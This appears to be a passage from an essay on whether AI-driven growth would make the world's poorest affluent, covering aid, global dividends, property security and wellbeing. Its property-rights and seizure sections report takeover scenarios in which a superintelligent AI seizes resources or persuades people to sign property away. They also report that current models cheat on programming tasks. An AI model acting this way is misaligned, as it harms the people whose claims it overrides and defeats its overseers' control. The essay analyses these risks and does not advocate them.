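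*What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* accounts for this problem in its cost estimate. The researchers used surveys from 34 countries, where 76% of the world's extremely poor people live, to train a program that sets each household's payment from facts officials can check, such as what the house is made of. Reducing extreme poverty to 1% of the world's population with these payments would cost $304 billion a year, which is 0.28% of world output and about an eighth of what people spend on alcohol. With the current poverty line of $3.00 a day, the cost in the 34 countries is 64% higher, which suggests a worldwide cost of a little under 0.5% of output.

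The poor countries couldn't pay for this alone. In the 34 countries, the payments would cost an average of 16% of national output. *Shortfall of domestic resources to eradicate extreme poverty by 2030* (2024) cites an earlier calculation that even a 50% tax on income above $10 a day would not raise enough in countries where output is below about $2,000 a person.

Rich countries could pay, but their aid is shrinking. The OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026) puts the total at $174.3 billion, or 0.26% of the donors' income, down from 0.34% in 2024. After adjusting for inflation and exchange rates, aid fell by 23.1% in a year, the largest fall on record, while the donors' economies grew by 1.7%. The United States accounted for three quarters of the fall. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden gave more than the United Nations target of 0.7% of income.

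The cost of ending extreme poverty was low long before these cuts. Foreign Policy's *The Price Is Right* (2011) guessed that even a wasteful programme of cash payments could end absolute poverty for less than $100 billion a year, or 0.25% of rich countries' output, which was less than they were already spending on aid. Governments have therefore been able to afford to end extreme poverty for at least 15 years and haven't done it, so greater wealth alone would not make them do it.

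### If donors were a hundred times richer

The best reply is that donors wouldn't need to become more generous, because the same fraction of a much larger income would be a much larger amount. The table assumes that donors keep giving 0.26% of their income, all of it in cash to poor people. It divides the money first among the 811 million people who now live on less than $3.00 a day, and then among the 3.7 billion who live on less than $8.30.

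| Donors' income compared with today | Total aid a year | Each of 811 million people | Each of 3.7 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | $174 billion | $215 | $47 |
| 10 times | $1.7 trillion | $2,150 | $470 |
| 100 times | $17 trillion | $21,500 | $4,700 |
| 1,000 times | $174 trillion | $215,000 | $47,000 |

A tenfold rise in donors' income would provide several times the money needed to end extreme poverty. Making the poorest affluent would take much more growth. Donors would have to become about 465 times richer for the same rate of giving to pay $100,000 a year to each of the 811 million, and about 2,100 times richer to pay that much to each of the 3.7 billion. Money buys more in poor countries, so somewhat less growth might be enough.

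Past giving offers some support for assuming a fixed rate. Rich countries gave 0.25% of their income in 2003 and, on the OECD's comparable measure, 0.25% in 2025, although they had become considerably richer. The rate has moved up and down, but wealth hasn't clearly made these countries more or less generous. The OECD expects the rate to fall to 0.21% by 2028, and aid to be 9.9% lower than in 2025. If donors kept to their 2025 rates, aid would instead be 4.4% higher.

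It is much less realistic to assume that all the money reaches the poorest. In 2025, donors counted as aid $23 billion that they had spent on refugees in their own countries. Ukraine received more direct aid from these donors and the EU's institutions than all the least developed countries combined. There were good reasons to help Ukraine, but the comparison shows that need alone doesn't decide where aid goes.

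Voters may be more generous than their governments. In a survey of 18 countries in early 2026, 73.5% of respondents in the rich countries supported giving 0.5% of their country's output to the governments of poor countries. Nearly as many supported giving it directly to people there, and 59.5% said they would donate 0.5% of their own income if everyone else in rich countries did too and this would end extreme poverty. Agreeing in a survey is easy, and aid had just fallen by nearly a quarter, but the answers are still evidence that many people would pay a small amount if they thought others were paying too.

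Poverty has fallen mainly because of economic growth, so its fall doesn't show that donations could do the same. The need for donations won't disappear soon either. By one forecast, the cost of ending extreme poverty will fall by only 17% between 2023 and 2030, because most of the remaining poor live in slow-growing countries. If robots also removed those countries' advantage in cheap labour, much of the poverty reduction that once came from growth would have to come from donations. At today's rate of giving, a world a hundred times richer could plausibly end extreme poverty, but donors would have to give several times as large a share of their income to make the poorest affluent. The payments abroad in *AI 2040* assume an increase of this kind.

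### A dividend for everyone on Earth

The Windfall Trust, which works on how to share wealth from AI, has explored a permanent system that wouldn't depend on yearly aid budgets. In *The Missing Institution*, the Trust's founding researcher, Yelizarova, proposes a dividend for every person in the world, perhaps from a global public wealth fund. She argues that this would be a right rather than charity, since AI companies train their models on knowledge that people everywhere helped to create. Payments could begin in the poorest communities and spread as the fund grew.

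Starting with the poorest would make the first stage affordable. A fund of about $6 trillion that paid out 5% a year would cover the $304 billion cost of nearly ending extreme poverty. The fund in Senator Sanders's bill would be large enough to do this, but its dividends would go to Americans.

Yelizarova considers several ways to raise the money and finds weaknesses in each. Companies that promised a share of their profits, as under the Windfall Clause, could move the profits elsewhere. The fund could own shares in AI companies, but it would have to buy them before anyone knew whether AI developers, chipmakers or their customers would make the most money. AI developers could require companies that replace many workers to pay into the fund, but a developer that waived the charge would attract customers from the others. Governments could tax AI profits and pass on some of the revenue, but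 each would face pressure to spend it at home.

There is no world government that could force any of them to pay. Korinek and Stiglitz see this as the main difference between sharing within a country and sharing between countries. A government can tax the winners from a new technology and compensate the losers if both live under its laws, but no institution can do this across borders, and governments care mainly about their own citizens. The fund would also need to keep its assets somewhere, and the country that held them could freeze or take them.

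Yelizarova's precedents all had a legal authority behind them. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a Native American nation, pays its members $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue, and tribal law protects the payments. Alaskans have less protection, because the state can cut its dividend when money is short. A farmer in Malawi who stopped receiving a worldwide dividend might have no court to go to.

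Getting money to people is probably the easiest part of sharing the gains. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* puts the cost of registering a household at about $1 to $3, and payment companies often charge 1% to 3% of each transfer. Countries without identity records or payment networks would have to build them first, and war could cut people off from payments. Large payments from abroad could raise the value of a country's currency and hurt its exporters. But in one large experiment in rural Kenya, each $1 of cash transfers expanded the village economies by about $2.50.

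Yelizarova expects political will to come from a crisis. She argues that countries built public pensions and schools after industrialisation disrupted people's lives, and that 44 nations founded the IMF and the World Bank in 1944, after a depression and during a world war. These examples show that governments can create institutions quickly once they want them. But the workers who won public pensions could usually strike or vote in the country that had to pay, and the governments that met in 1944 needed one another as trading partners and allies. If robots did the work, people in Malawi could put much less pressure on the countries that owned the robots.

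## What would keep ordinary people's claims on the wealth secure?

A share in a robot factory is an entry in a company's register. It earns money only because the company pays dividends and a court would order the company to pay if it refused. Pensions, public payments and a worldwide dividend need enforcement too. If the most powerful people or machines ignored these claims, nobody could live on them, however rich the world had become.

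### AI that people don't control

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, objected to Trammell and Patel's essay on inequality. He found it bizarre to treat property rights as laws of physics that a superintelligence would have to obey, and compared this to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea.

*On Owning Galaxies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that property lasts only while someone with enough force protects it. The Spanish took the Aztecs' gold because they had the stronger army. An AI more powerful than every army and police force could take what it wanted in the same way. It would have little reason to hand the world's resources to people who might later replace it. It might not need to break the law, since it could probably talk people into signing their property away.

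Patel answers that the argument about inequality assumes people still own the machines. The optimistic case can't just assume this, because it depends on people actually keeping ownership or some other claim on the wealth.

The end of private property would not always be bad for the poorest, who have very little of it. *On Owning Galaxies* points out that an AI that cared about humanity's interests would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it arrived. It might share everything out. Scott Alexander isn't optimistic about this possibility in Astral Codex Ten, because companies would have to tell their AI systems to use their own moral judgment.

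In a comment on the LessWrong post, Alexander suggests that property is more likely to survive through AI trained to obey the law. AI companies publish documents that set out how their models should behave, and train the models to follow them. The rules resemble instructions to a good remote employee, such as serving users well and obeying the law. If this training still worked for much more capable AI, those systems would uphold existing law, and money and shares could keep their value simply because nobody had replaced them.

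Other commenters reply that today's models cheat on programming tasks, so they haven't fully absorbed the rules. They add that rules for a chatbot may not be enough for a machine that could overthrow a government. Alexander accepts that no current method is reliable enough, but he claims that if people keep control of AI, improved versions of today's methods are a plausible reason why.

### Could AI systems have their own reasons to respect property?

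Property might also survive if AI systems benefited from it. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that people and AI systems will by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by attacking, whether or not the other attacks. Suppose each side gets 3 if both are peaceful and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Attacking is then better against a peaceful opponent (5 rather than 3) and against a hostile one (1 rather than 0), so both attack and each gets 1 instead of 3.

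Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as companies can. People and AI systems could then both profit from trade. If trade raised the value of peace to 6, neither side would gain by attacking a partner it expected to stay peaceful.

But people need something to sell. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi explains that Salib and Goldstein expect AI systems to want human labour, for instance to maintain data centres. Under full automation, machines could do that work. Assadi therefore relies on a different motive. He thinks AI systems that owned property would leave people's property alone even if people did no work, because taking it could disrupt the capital markets the AI systems used.

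One commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* notes some support for this idea in biology. John Maynard Smith showed how respect for ownership can evolve without laws. Suppose two animals want a territory worth 10, and the loser of a fight suffers an injury worth −30. If they are evenly matched, each averages −10 from a fight. Animals that defend what they already hold, and give way when another animal got there first, never fight one another. They average 5 if each arrives first half the time. An animal that always fights averages 0 among them, because it gains 10 when it arrives first and loses 10 on average when it doesn't.

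The result depends on the animals being evenly matched. If one could win every fight without injury, it would take every territory. AI systems of similar strength might therefore respect one another's property and still take everything that belonged to people. In a close historical parallel, the nineteenth-century United States took enormous areas of land from Native Americans while its courts protected settlers' property and its capital markets flourished. Assadi's argument is therefore better evidence that property rights would survive than that people would keep their property.

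### Seizure by a few people

Even if AI systems obey people, some people could use them to rob others. The blogger Fernando Borretti argues in *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* that shareholders in AI companies would be easy victims. In his scenario, machines do all the work and fight the wars, and the state enforces property rights. When a war comes and the government wants the factories, the owners can sue, but they have no army and no skills that anyone needs. The government arrests them and changes some names in a database, and the next day the machines continue their work for a new owner.

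Governments that confiscate property today usually suffer for it, because investors leave and managers stop trying. Borretti argues, however, that an obedient AI would work just as hard for the state. This argument is convincing under full automation, when the government could also reinvest the profits itself, but less so for the years before, when it would still need engineers and foreign investors.

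Confiscation might not hurt people who own no shares. An elected government that took over the robot factories could pay everyone a dividend from the profits. But a government that didn't have to answer to voters could cancel pensions and public payments as easily as it could seize shares. Borretti's argument therefore implies that who controls the state matters more to the poorest than whether private property is secure.

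A company might try to seize power before a government did, but Alexander thinks this would be hard for a chief executive to do alone. The AI's published rules would not include helping with a coup, so the executive would have to change them openly or secretly train the models to follow different ones. Secret training could take months and would need highly skilled staff, any of whom could alert the government. Alexander notes that members of OpenAI's earlier safety teams criticised Altman publicly, left and founded competitors, which suggests that he would struggle to recruit such staff for a conspiracy.

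Commenters suggest easier routes. An executive could take a series of steps that each looked harmless but together let them replace the official rules at the last moment. Or a whole company could act against everyone else, so that no employee had to betray a colleague. AI could also take over the training of new models, leaving fewer people to notice a change. Alexander's argument therefore weakens as companies automate their research and rely less on large human teams.

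### Governments that don't need their people

Ordinary people could lose their influence without a coup. The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, starts from two selfish reasons for governments to look after people. Educated, healthy workers pay more tax, and dissatisfied people can vote leaders out or rebel. A government that builds a school can expect to recover some of the money by taxing the pupils' later earnings. If machines did all the work, the government would get no such return from the school, but it could collect tax from a new data centre.

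Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If rich countries came to depend this heavily on taxes from AI companies, their governments would have less reason to care whether citizens could earn a living.

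*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to leaders and owners. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because nothing works without them. Workers spend their wages as consumers, and consumer spending is about 70% of US GDP. Officials can interpret a harsh law leniently, and soldiers can refuse to shoot. During the attempted Soviet coup of August 1991, special forces refused orders to storm the Russian parliament that a robot army might have followed, and the coup collapsed within days.

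This loss of influence can happen without anyone planning it. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose customers to one that lets AI decide faster, and a country that keeps human generals may fear one that replaces them with AI. Each change can make the next one harder to resist. Companies that have profited from automation can spend the money lobbying for more of it, and workers who have lost their jobs have less money to oppose them with.

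Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live well but control a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which AI systems outbid them for land, energy and materials until they struggle to meet basic needs. The poorest could be affluent only in the first case. If output grew a thousandfold and people's share of it fell to 1%, their average income would still be about $268,000. But if their share kept falling faster than output grew, they would eventually become poor.

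Owners could also fall behind without anyone taking their property. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares them to the landowners of the industrial revolution. Industrialists started with much less wealth but soon overtook the landed families, because factories earned far more than farmland. Advanced AI could likewise create new kinds of assets, and AI systems might recognise the best ones before human investors did. But the landowners mostly stayed rich in absolute terms, so the comparison is better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute disempowerment.

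The mechanism behind gradual disempowerment is plausible, but its end point is much less certain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. They also require voters to give up their influence or notice the danger too late. Pensioners are a partial counterexample. Most no longer work or serve in the army, yet governments still pay them. Politicians protect these payments because pensioners vote, but pensioners also have working children, and most workers expect to retire. A whole population without work would have no such allies among the people the state still needed.

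### The experience of oil states

Governments that live on oil money already depend less on taxpayers, and some treat their people well while others with similar amounts of money don't. The Intelligence Curse quotes a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog between Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, had long-ruling autocrats, and later earned a little over $8,000 a person each year from natural resources. Child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money.

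Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by the threat of revolt. Rulers who feared an uprising built schools and clinics to keep people loyal, and rulers who felt safe kept the money. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect people from a government with advanced AI, which could use surveillance to find rebels early and drones to defeat them. They add that a ruler who pays for welfare out of fear can stop when the fear passes.

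Norway offers the best reason for optimism. Its government owns an enormous oil fund, and its people are among the healthiest and richest in the world. But it had been a stable democracy with honest officials for decades before it found oil. The Intelligence Curse cites research by Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already relatively democratic did not.

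Economists and political scientists disagree about whether a general "resource curse" exists. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over many decades and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make them less democratic. Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that the harm appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries and began to keep most of the profits. A separate, economic version of the curse is that oil drives out manufacturing. Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse?*, argues that experience in the United States, Australia, Chile and Norway does not support it.

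This evidence is more encouraging for people in established democracies, which could tax AI companies much as Norway taxes oil companies, than for people in autocracies. No oil state fully tests the argument, however, because even Saudi Arabia needs human soldiers, police and officials, and Norway still gets most of its revenue from sources other than oil. Even the states that share their oil and gas wealth widely share it mainly with their own citizens. Norway's fund belongs to Norwegians, and Qatar's migrant workers get little of the country's gas money.

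### A century of rising social spending

Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, expect democracies to keep sharing wealth because social spending has risen along with incomes for a century. They also argue that the rich have only modest influence on politics. They say that research consistently finds campaign spending has small effects on voters, and that if the rich controlled policy, welfare programmes would not be the largest items in most government budgets.

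Social spending has grown, but rising incomes may not be the main cause. In *Growing Public* (2004), the economic historian Peter Lindert traced the growth to the spread of voting rights and the ageing of the population as well as to rising incomes. Average social spending in rich countries has stayed at roughly a fifth of GDP since about 2010, although incomes have continued to rise.

War has also led countries to tax the rich more heavily. *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage's study of two centuries of taxation in 20 countries, found that neither democracy nor high inequality was usually enough to produce very high taxes on the rich. The largest increases came when countries conscripted millions of men for the world wars, and people argued that if the poor had to fight, the rich should pay. That argument would no longer apply if robots did the fighting.

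*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, is the best-known research suggesting that the rich have substantial political influence. They compared 1,779 proposed policies with the opinions of Americans at different incomes. The government adopted about 18% of the changes that one in five affluent people supported, and about 45% of those that four in five supported. Once they accounted for the views of the affluent and of interest groups, the average citizen's views made almost no difference to whether a policy was adopted.

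Later work weakened this result. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), found that affluent and middle-income Americans agreed on about 90% of the same proposals. On the rest, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. In both studies, "affluent" meant people near the top tenth of incomes, so neither measured the influence of billionaires. Besides winning votes, money can get donors access to politicians. In an experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016), members of Congress and their senior staff were three to four times as likely to meet a group of constituents if they knew that its members had donated.

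On balance, Barnett and colleagues are right that the rich don't control American policy, and that existing welfare states are good evidence of this. But this research covers a country where most voters are also workers and taxpayers, so it can't show how much influence voters would keep if they were neither.

Borretti also thinks the rich have little political power. Barnett and colleagues conclude from this that voters can tax the rich, but Borretti concludes that the state can rob them and then ignore everyone else. Who is right depends on whether voters can still remove a government that has machines to do its work and fight its wars.

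### Power from being able to disrupt

Trammell and Patel think voters could keep that power. As long as democracy lasts, they expect sharing the wealth to become easier, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings as a reward for hard work. Voters also tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages, so they might be more willing to tax it.

The harder question is whether democracy would last. According to one theory, it spread because industry gave power to large numbers of workers who could organise, which suggests that it would fade once nobody needed their work. Trammell and Patel reply that power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them, so people with no economic role might still be able to cause enough trouble that governments had to listen. They also compare political power to physical fitness, which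 used to be a by-product of work. When work became less physical, people could go to a gym to stay fit, and a society could likewise deliberately preserve the political power that workers once had automatically.

Their main example of destructive power is that AI might help more people engineer biological weapons. In a comment on the essay, Kulveit objects that such weapons mostly threaten people, so a state that runs on machines would have little to fear from them. He adds that if ordinary people could do so much damage, a self-interested state would want fewer of them or would control them more tightly.

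This form of power is also risky because even if only one person in a million were willing to release a deadly virus, that would be about 8,300 people worldwide. Trammell and Patel themselves hope for a kind of power that couldn't cripple the world. A strike is a better model, because it stops production without killing anyone and ends when the two sides agree. To replace strikes, citizens would need something like the switches for shutting down machines that Trammell and Ho imagine, and they would have to secure those switches while governments still needed their consent.

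### Agreeing before anyone has won

The companies and countries competing to build advanced AI don't yet know who will win. Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn argue in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020) that this uncertainty gives the competitors a reason to agree in advance to share the gains. Each would give up the chance of getting everything in return for protection against getting very little.

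Suppose two countries are competing, and the winner's income will rise a thousandfold while the loser's stays the same. Suppose also that each tenfold rise in income is equally valuable to them, so that going from 1 to 10 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Winning is then worth three tenfold rises, and an even chance of winning is worth one and a half, the same as a guaranteed 32-fold rise. An equal split would give each country about 500 times its present income, so both should prefer it. The table shows how this changes as one country pulls ahead.

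| Leader's chance of winning | Guaranteed rise in income it would accept instead | Most it would give up for a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32-fold | 97% of the prize |
| 90% | 501-fold | 50% |
| 99% | 933-fold | 7% |
| 100% | 1,000-fold | Nothing |

Once a country has won, only generosity would make it share. The argument also fails for a leader who values each extra unit of wealth as much as the last, or who mainly wants to be more powerful than everyone else. Such a leader would value a 50% chance of getting all the wealth at least as much as a guaranteed half of it.

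Most people live in countries that have no chance of winning the race, so the competitors don't need to offer them anything. Including them would be cheap, since a $100,000 floor for everyone would take only 0.37% of output after thousandfold growth. Some of these countries have something to bargain with today. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan has many of the factories that use those machines. Malawi has no comparable advantage, so its people would depend on a richer country insisting that the agreement cover everyone.

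Workers also have more to bargain with before the transition than after it, because they can still strike, they pay most of the taxes and they serve in the armed forces. There is still time to negotiate, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI greatly accelerates research. They calculate that if history had moved ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Legislatures that take years to pass a law would struggle to design a new political settlement at that speed.

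Starting early has its own difficulties. Politicians have little reason to work on sharing wealth that may never exist, and competitors who each feel sure of winning will see no need for insurance. Signing the Windfall Clause would cost most leading AI companies almost nothing today, yet none has publicly signed it, so a low cost is evidently not enough by itself to get agreement.

### What could make a promise binding

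The winner of the race could break its promise, so a signed agreement is not enough. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), describe this problem in nineteenth-century Europe. When revolution threatened, elites could promise to share their wealth, but poor people had good reason to expect them to stop once the danger had passed. Extending the vote was more credible, because it gave poor people lasting power over taxes and spending.

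The equivalent today would be to hand over assets or control before the transition, rather than promise money afterwards. A public fund that already owns shares in AI companies is harder to deprive of its income than one waiting for a donation. A company can drop a promise about future money, as OpenAI did with its cap on investors' returns. Still, a government that controlled all the machines could confiscate the fund's shares.

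Agreements would therefore be safest if no single party could seize everything. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across several democratic countries, and ensuring many parties have access to the best AI. If one country broke the agreement, the others could stop supplying it with chips. This would work only while it needed their chips, so the agreement would also have to stop any member from secretly building a complete supply chain of its own.

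Inspections could help keep ordinary people's claims secure. A commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* describes a system in which different parties choose the inspectors and no one controls all the sensors, much as international inspectors monitor nuclear sites. The commenter warns that it would work only if the parties were about equally powerful and could punish cheating.

As another possible safeguard, developers could train AI systems to refuse orders to overthrow a government or cancel the agreed payments, and require several countries to approve any change to those rules. This would restore something like the soldier's ability to refuse an order. But today's training methods aren't reliable enough to guarantee that the systems would refuse, and governments would have to accept weapons that might disobey them.

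## Would much greater wealth make the poorest people's lives go well?

Even if every promise held and the worst-off person on Earth received $100,000 a year, the optimistic case would still depend on the money improving that person's life. It very likely would, because someone who now lives on $3 a day could then afford plenty of food, a solid house and a doctor. It is less clear how much the money would help, and whether people would lose something else once nobody needed their work.

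### Income and life satisfaction

Pollsters often measure life satisfaction by asking people where they stand on an imaginary ladder, with the worst life they could have at 0 and the best at 10. In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World* (2025), the economist Betsey Stevenson reviews what such surveys have found. Richer people are more satisfied than poorer people in every country, people in richer countries are more satisfied on average, and satisfaction tends to rise as countries grow richer.

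Satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so equal percentage increases bring equal gains. Raising someone's income from $1,000 to $2,000 a year adds as much satisfaction as raising it from $100,000 to $200,000, which takes a hundred times as much money. The money that would double one affluent person's income could instead double the incomes of 91 people on the extreme-poverty line. Stevenson concludes that rapid growth could raise average wellbeing a lot if people shared the gains widely, but much less if the rich kept most of them.

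Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective well-being and income*, found that money keeps mattering after people have met their basic needs, contrary to what many researchers used to think. This held within and between countries, and for several definitions of basic needs. Matthew Killingsworth and Daniel Kahneman had published conflicting results on whether day-to-day happiness levels off, and they resolved the conflict in a joint 2023 paper. For most of the employed Americans they studied, happiness kept rising with income. For roughly the unhappiest fifth, it rose until about $100,000 a year and then stopped, perhaps because money can't cure grief or depression. Even for this group, higher income went with greater happiness up to about the income projected in the optimistic case.

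A chart that Stevenson presented at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston puts the slope for 25 large countries at about 0.35. In standard deviations of life satisfaction, the predicted gain is

gain = 0.35 × ln(new income / old income)

The natural logarithm of 10 is 2.3, so a tenfold rise in income predicts a gain of 0.8 standard deviations. A standard deviation is a little over two points on the ladder, so the gain is nearly two points. A hundredfold rise predicts twice as much.

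| Income now | After a tenfold rise | After a hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| $1,095 (extreme-poverty line) | $10,950, about 1.8 points higher | $109,500, about 3.5 points higher |
| $100,000 (affluent benchmark) | $1 million, about 1.8 points higher | $10 million, about 3.5 points higher |

The predictions for the affluent person are much less believable. Someone who starts at 7.5 would end up at 11 on a ladder that stops at 10. The chart covers household incomes from $500 to $128,000, so it contains no evidence about people on $10 million. By contrast, many people already live at every income level between the poverty line and $100,000.

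Even in that range, the surveys mostly compare different people, and some of them may earn more because they are healthy or cheerful. A Norwegian on $100,000 also has good hospitals and honest courts, which a dividend wouldn't automatically provide to a farmer in Malawi.

Other changes can also cancel the benefit of a higher income. The share of Americans who call themselves very happy has fallen since the early 1990s, although incomes have risen. Stevenson thinks one reason may be that most of the gains went to people who were already rich. She also points to loneliness. The time Americans spent with friends fell from 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 in 2020.

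### A century of medicine in ten years

Life-satisfaction surveys include only living people, so they don't measure early death, one of the worst effects of poverty. For example, a child who dies of malaria at the age of two doesn't lower her country's score.

Amodei expects AI to do more for health than for almost anything else. He guesses that it could produce the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. In his view, more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, and the field mainly lacks people clever enough to make such discoveries. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. He thinks that with far more talent, discoveries like this could come at least ten times as often. He expects the results to include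 cures for most mental illness, a fall of 95% or more in cancer deaths, and a human lifespan of about 150 years.

Amodei also says AI would be held back because cells take days to grow, trials in people can take years, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. He therefore doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, and he says he did not use a rigorous method to produce his list of results.

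The lifespan of 150 is the weakest item on that list. Amodei calls it "on trend" because life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to 75, but much of that increase came from fewer children dying. If a third of children die at the age of one and everyone else lives to 60, life expectancy is about 40. If those children also lived to 60, it would rise to 60 without anyone living past that age. Reaching 150 would require slowing ageing, as Amodei acknowledges, and no treatment has been shown to do this in people.

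Two developments in 2026 test parts of his forecast. In September, Insilico Medicine (2026) gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that the company found with generative AI. Phase 3 is the large final test before a company asks for approval. According to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026), the trial will compare the drug with a placebo in 320 patients at 47 Chinese hospitals over 52 weeks, and measure how quickly the patients lose lung capacity.

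Insilico chose the rentosertib molecule in early 2021, after about 18 months of work. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three or four years if all goes well, by which time testing would have taken about six times as long as discovery. AI researchers could find a hundred such drugs at once, but each would still need a year of breathing tests on patients. Amodei argues, however, that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work, and that regulators approve very effective ones much faster. Nobody knows yet how well rentosertib works, so we can't use it to test his claim.

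The other development is a diagnostic system, described in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), in which several AI "doctors" question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. On very hard cases from a medical journal, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could look things up. On more ordinary emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. The physicians were generalists, however, and a real hospital would send the hardest cases to specialists. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation didn't establish whether any patient would do better. In the Kenyan and Nigerian trials, advice that seemed good made little or no measurable difference to care or recovery, so these scores are stronger evidence of AI's medical knowledge than of how much it would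 improve health.

### Why extra years could matter more than extra goods

The poorest people have the most years of life to gain. Life expectancy is about 54 in Nigeria and 85 in Japan. About one child in 15 in sub-Saharan Africa dies before age five, compared with about one in 200 in rich countries.

A crude way to compare longer life with higher income is to multiply a person's place on the ladder by the number of years they live. Someone at 4 who lives for 54 years scores 216. A tenfold rise in income would lift them to about 5.8 and their score to 313. Thirty extra years at 4, which would give them a Japanese lifespan, would raise the score slightly more, to 336. But if a life at 2 is no better than not being alive, only the points above 2 should count, and the higher income is then worth more, with a score of 205 compared with 168 for the longer life. Longer life is therefore worth most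 to people whose lives are already fairly good, and each gain makes the other more valuable.

Most of the gap between Nigeria and Japan could close without any new science. Many of the children who die in poor countries die of malaria, diarrhoea, pneumonia or complications at birth, and doctors can already prevent or treat most of these cases. Money for clinics, clean water and nurses would save many lives even if Amodei's medical forecast turned out to be completely wrong. New science would help most where it made delivery easier. For instance, if a malaria vaccine worked after one dose, health workers would not have to find the same child several times.

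Amodei guesses that perhaps half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years. He cites the eradication of smallpox as a precedent. Recent cuts in health aid suggest that a shortage of donors could make the benefits spread more slowly than he hopes.

### Purpose in rich and poor countries

People who worry about a future without work often fear that it would be pointless rather than unpleasant. The philosopher John Danaher calls one version of this worry the severance problem: if machines do everything, people's actions no longer affect what happens in the world, so they lose the sense of having achieved something. In *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, Marinescu adds Danaher's related worry that people would have fewer chances to contribute anything of value to others.

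Higher incomes won't necessarily make up for this. Gallup asked people in 132 countries whether they felt their lives had an important purpose or meaning, and those in poor countries were more likely to say yes. Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener, who analysed the answers, found that the difference disappeared once they accounted for religion. People in poor countries are more religious, and religious people are more likely to feel that their lives have a purpose.

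This finding is weak evidence about what would happen to a religious farmer in Malawi who suddenly had $100,000 a year. The Gallup data give no reason to expect her sense of purpose to fall if she kept her faith, family and neighbours, though her grandchildren's might fall if they grew up rich and stopped going to church.

Stevenson, quoted by the Ford School at the University of Michigan, where she teaches, also concludes that most American workers don't get meaning from their work, and that purpose comes from people's connections in their community. The comparison between countries only weakly supports the claim about work, because people in poor countries work too, often for longer hours. It shows that people can have a sense of purpose without much money, but not that they can have it without anything useful to do.

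A more helpful survey, run by the Japanese government in 2024, asked people how much *ikigai*, or sense that life is worth living, they felt. Richer people reported slightly more of it, but volunteering and taking part in the community were much more strongly linked to it. The survey doesn't show whether volunteering gives people *ikigai* or whether people who have it are more inclined to volunteer.

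Amodei thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships, and that people can enjoy a difficult project even if a machine could do it better. Most people aren't the best in the world at anything now, and it doesn't seem to bother them.

American housewives in the 1950s and 1960s are a harder case for this view. Washing machines and vacuum cleaners took over much of their heaviest work, and many lived in comfortable homes with families they loved. At first, Stevenson writes, standards of housekeeping rose to fill the time, and mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework in 1965. But Betty Friedan found that many felt their lives had no purpose. The share of women in the labour force rose from less than a third to 60% by the end of the century. The housewives' unhappiness suggests that comfort and family aren't enough for everyone, but they also had few legal rights and depended on their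 husbands' money, so we can't attribute it only to not having a job.

### Money without losing a job

Job loss usually takes away a wage, a routine and a position in society at once. Cash-transfer trials help separate the effects of these losses, because they raise people's incomes and leave them free to keep working.

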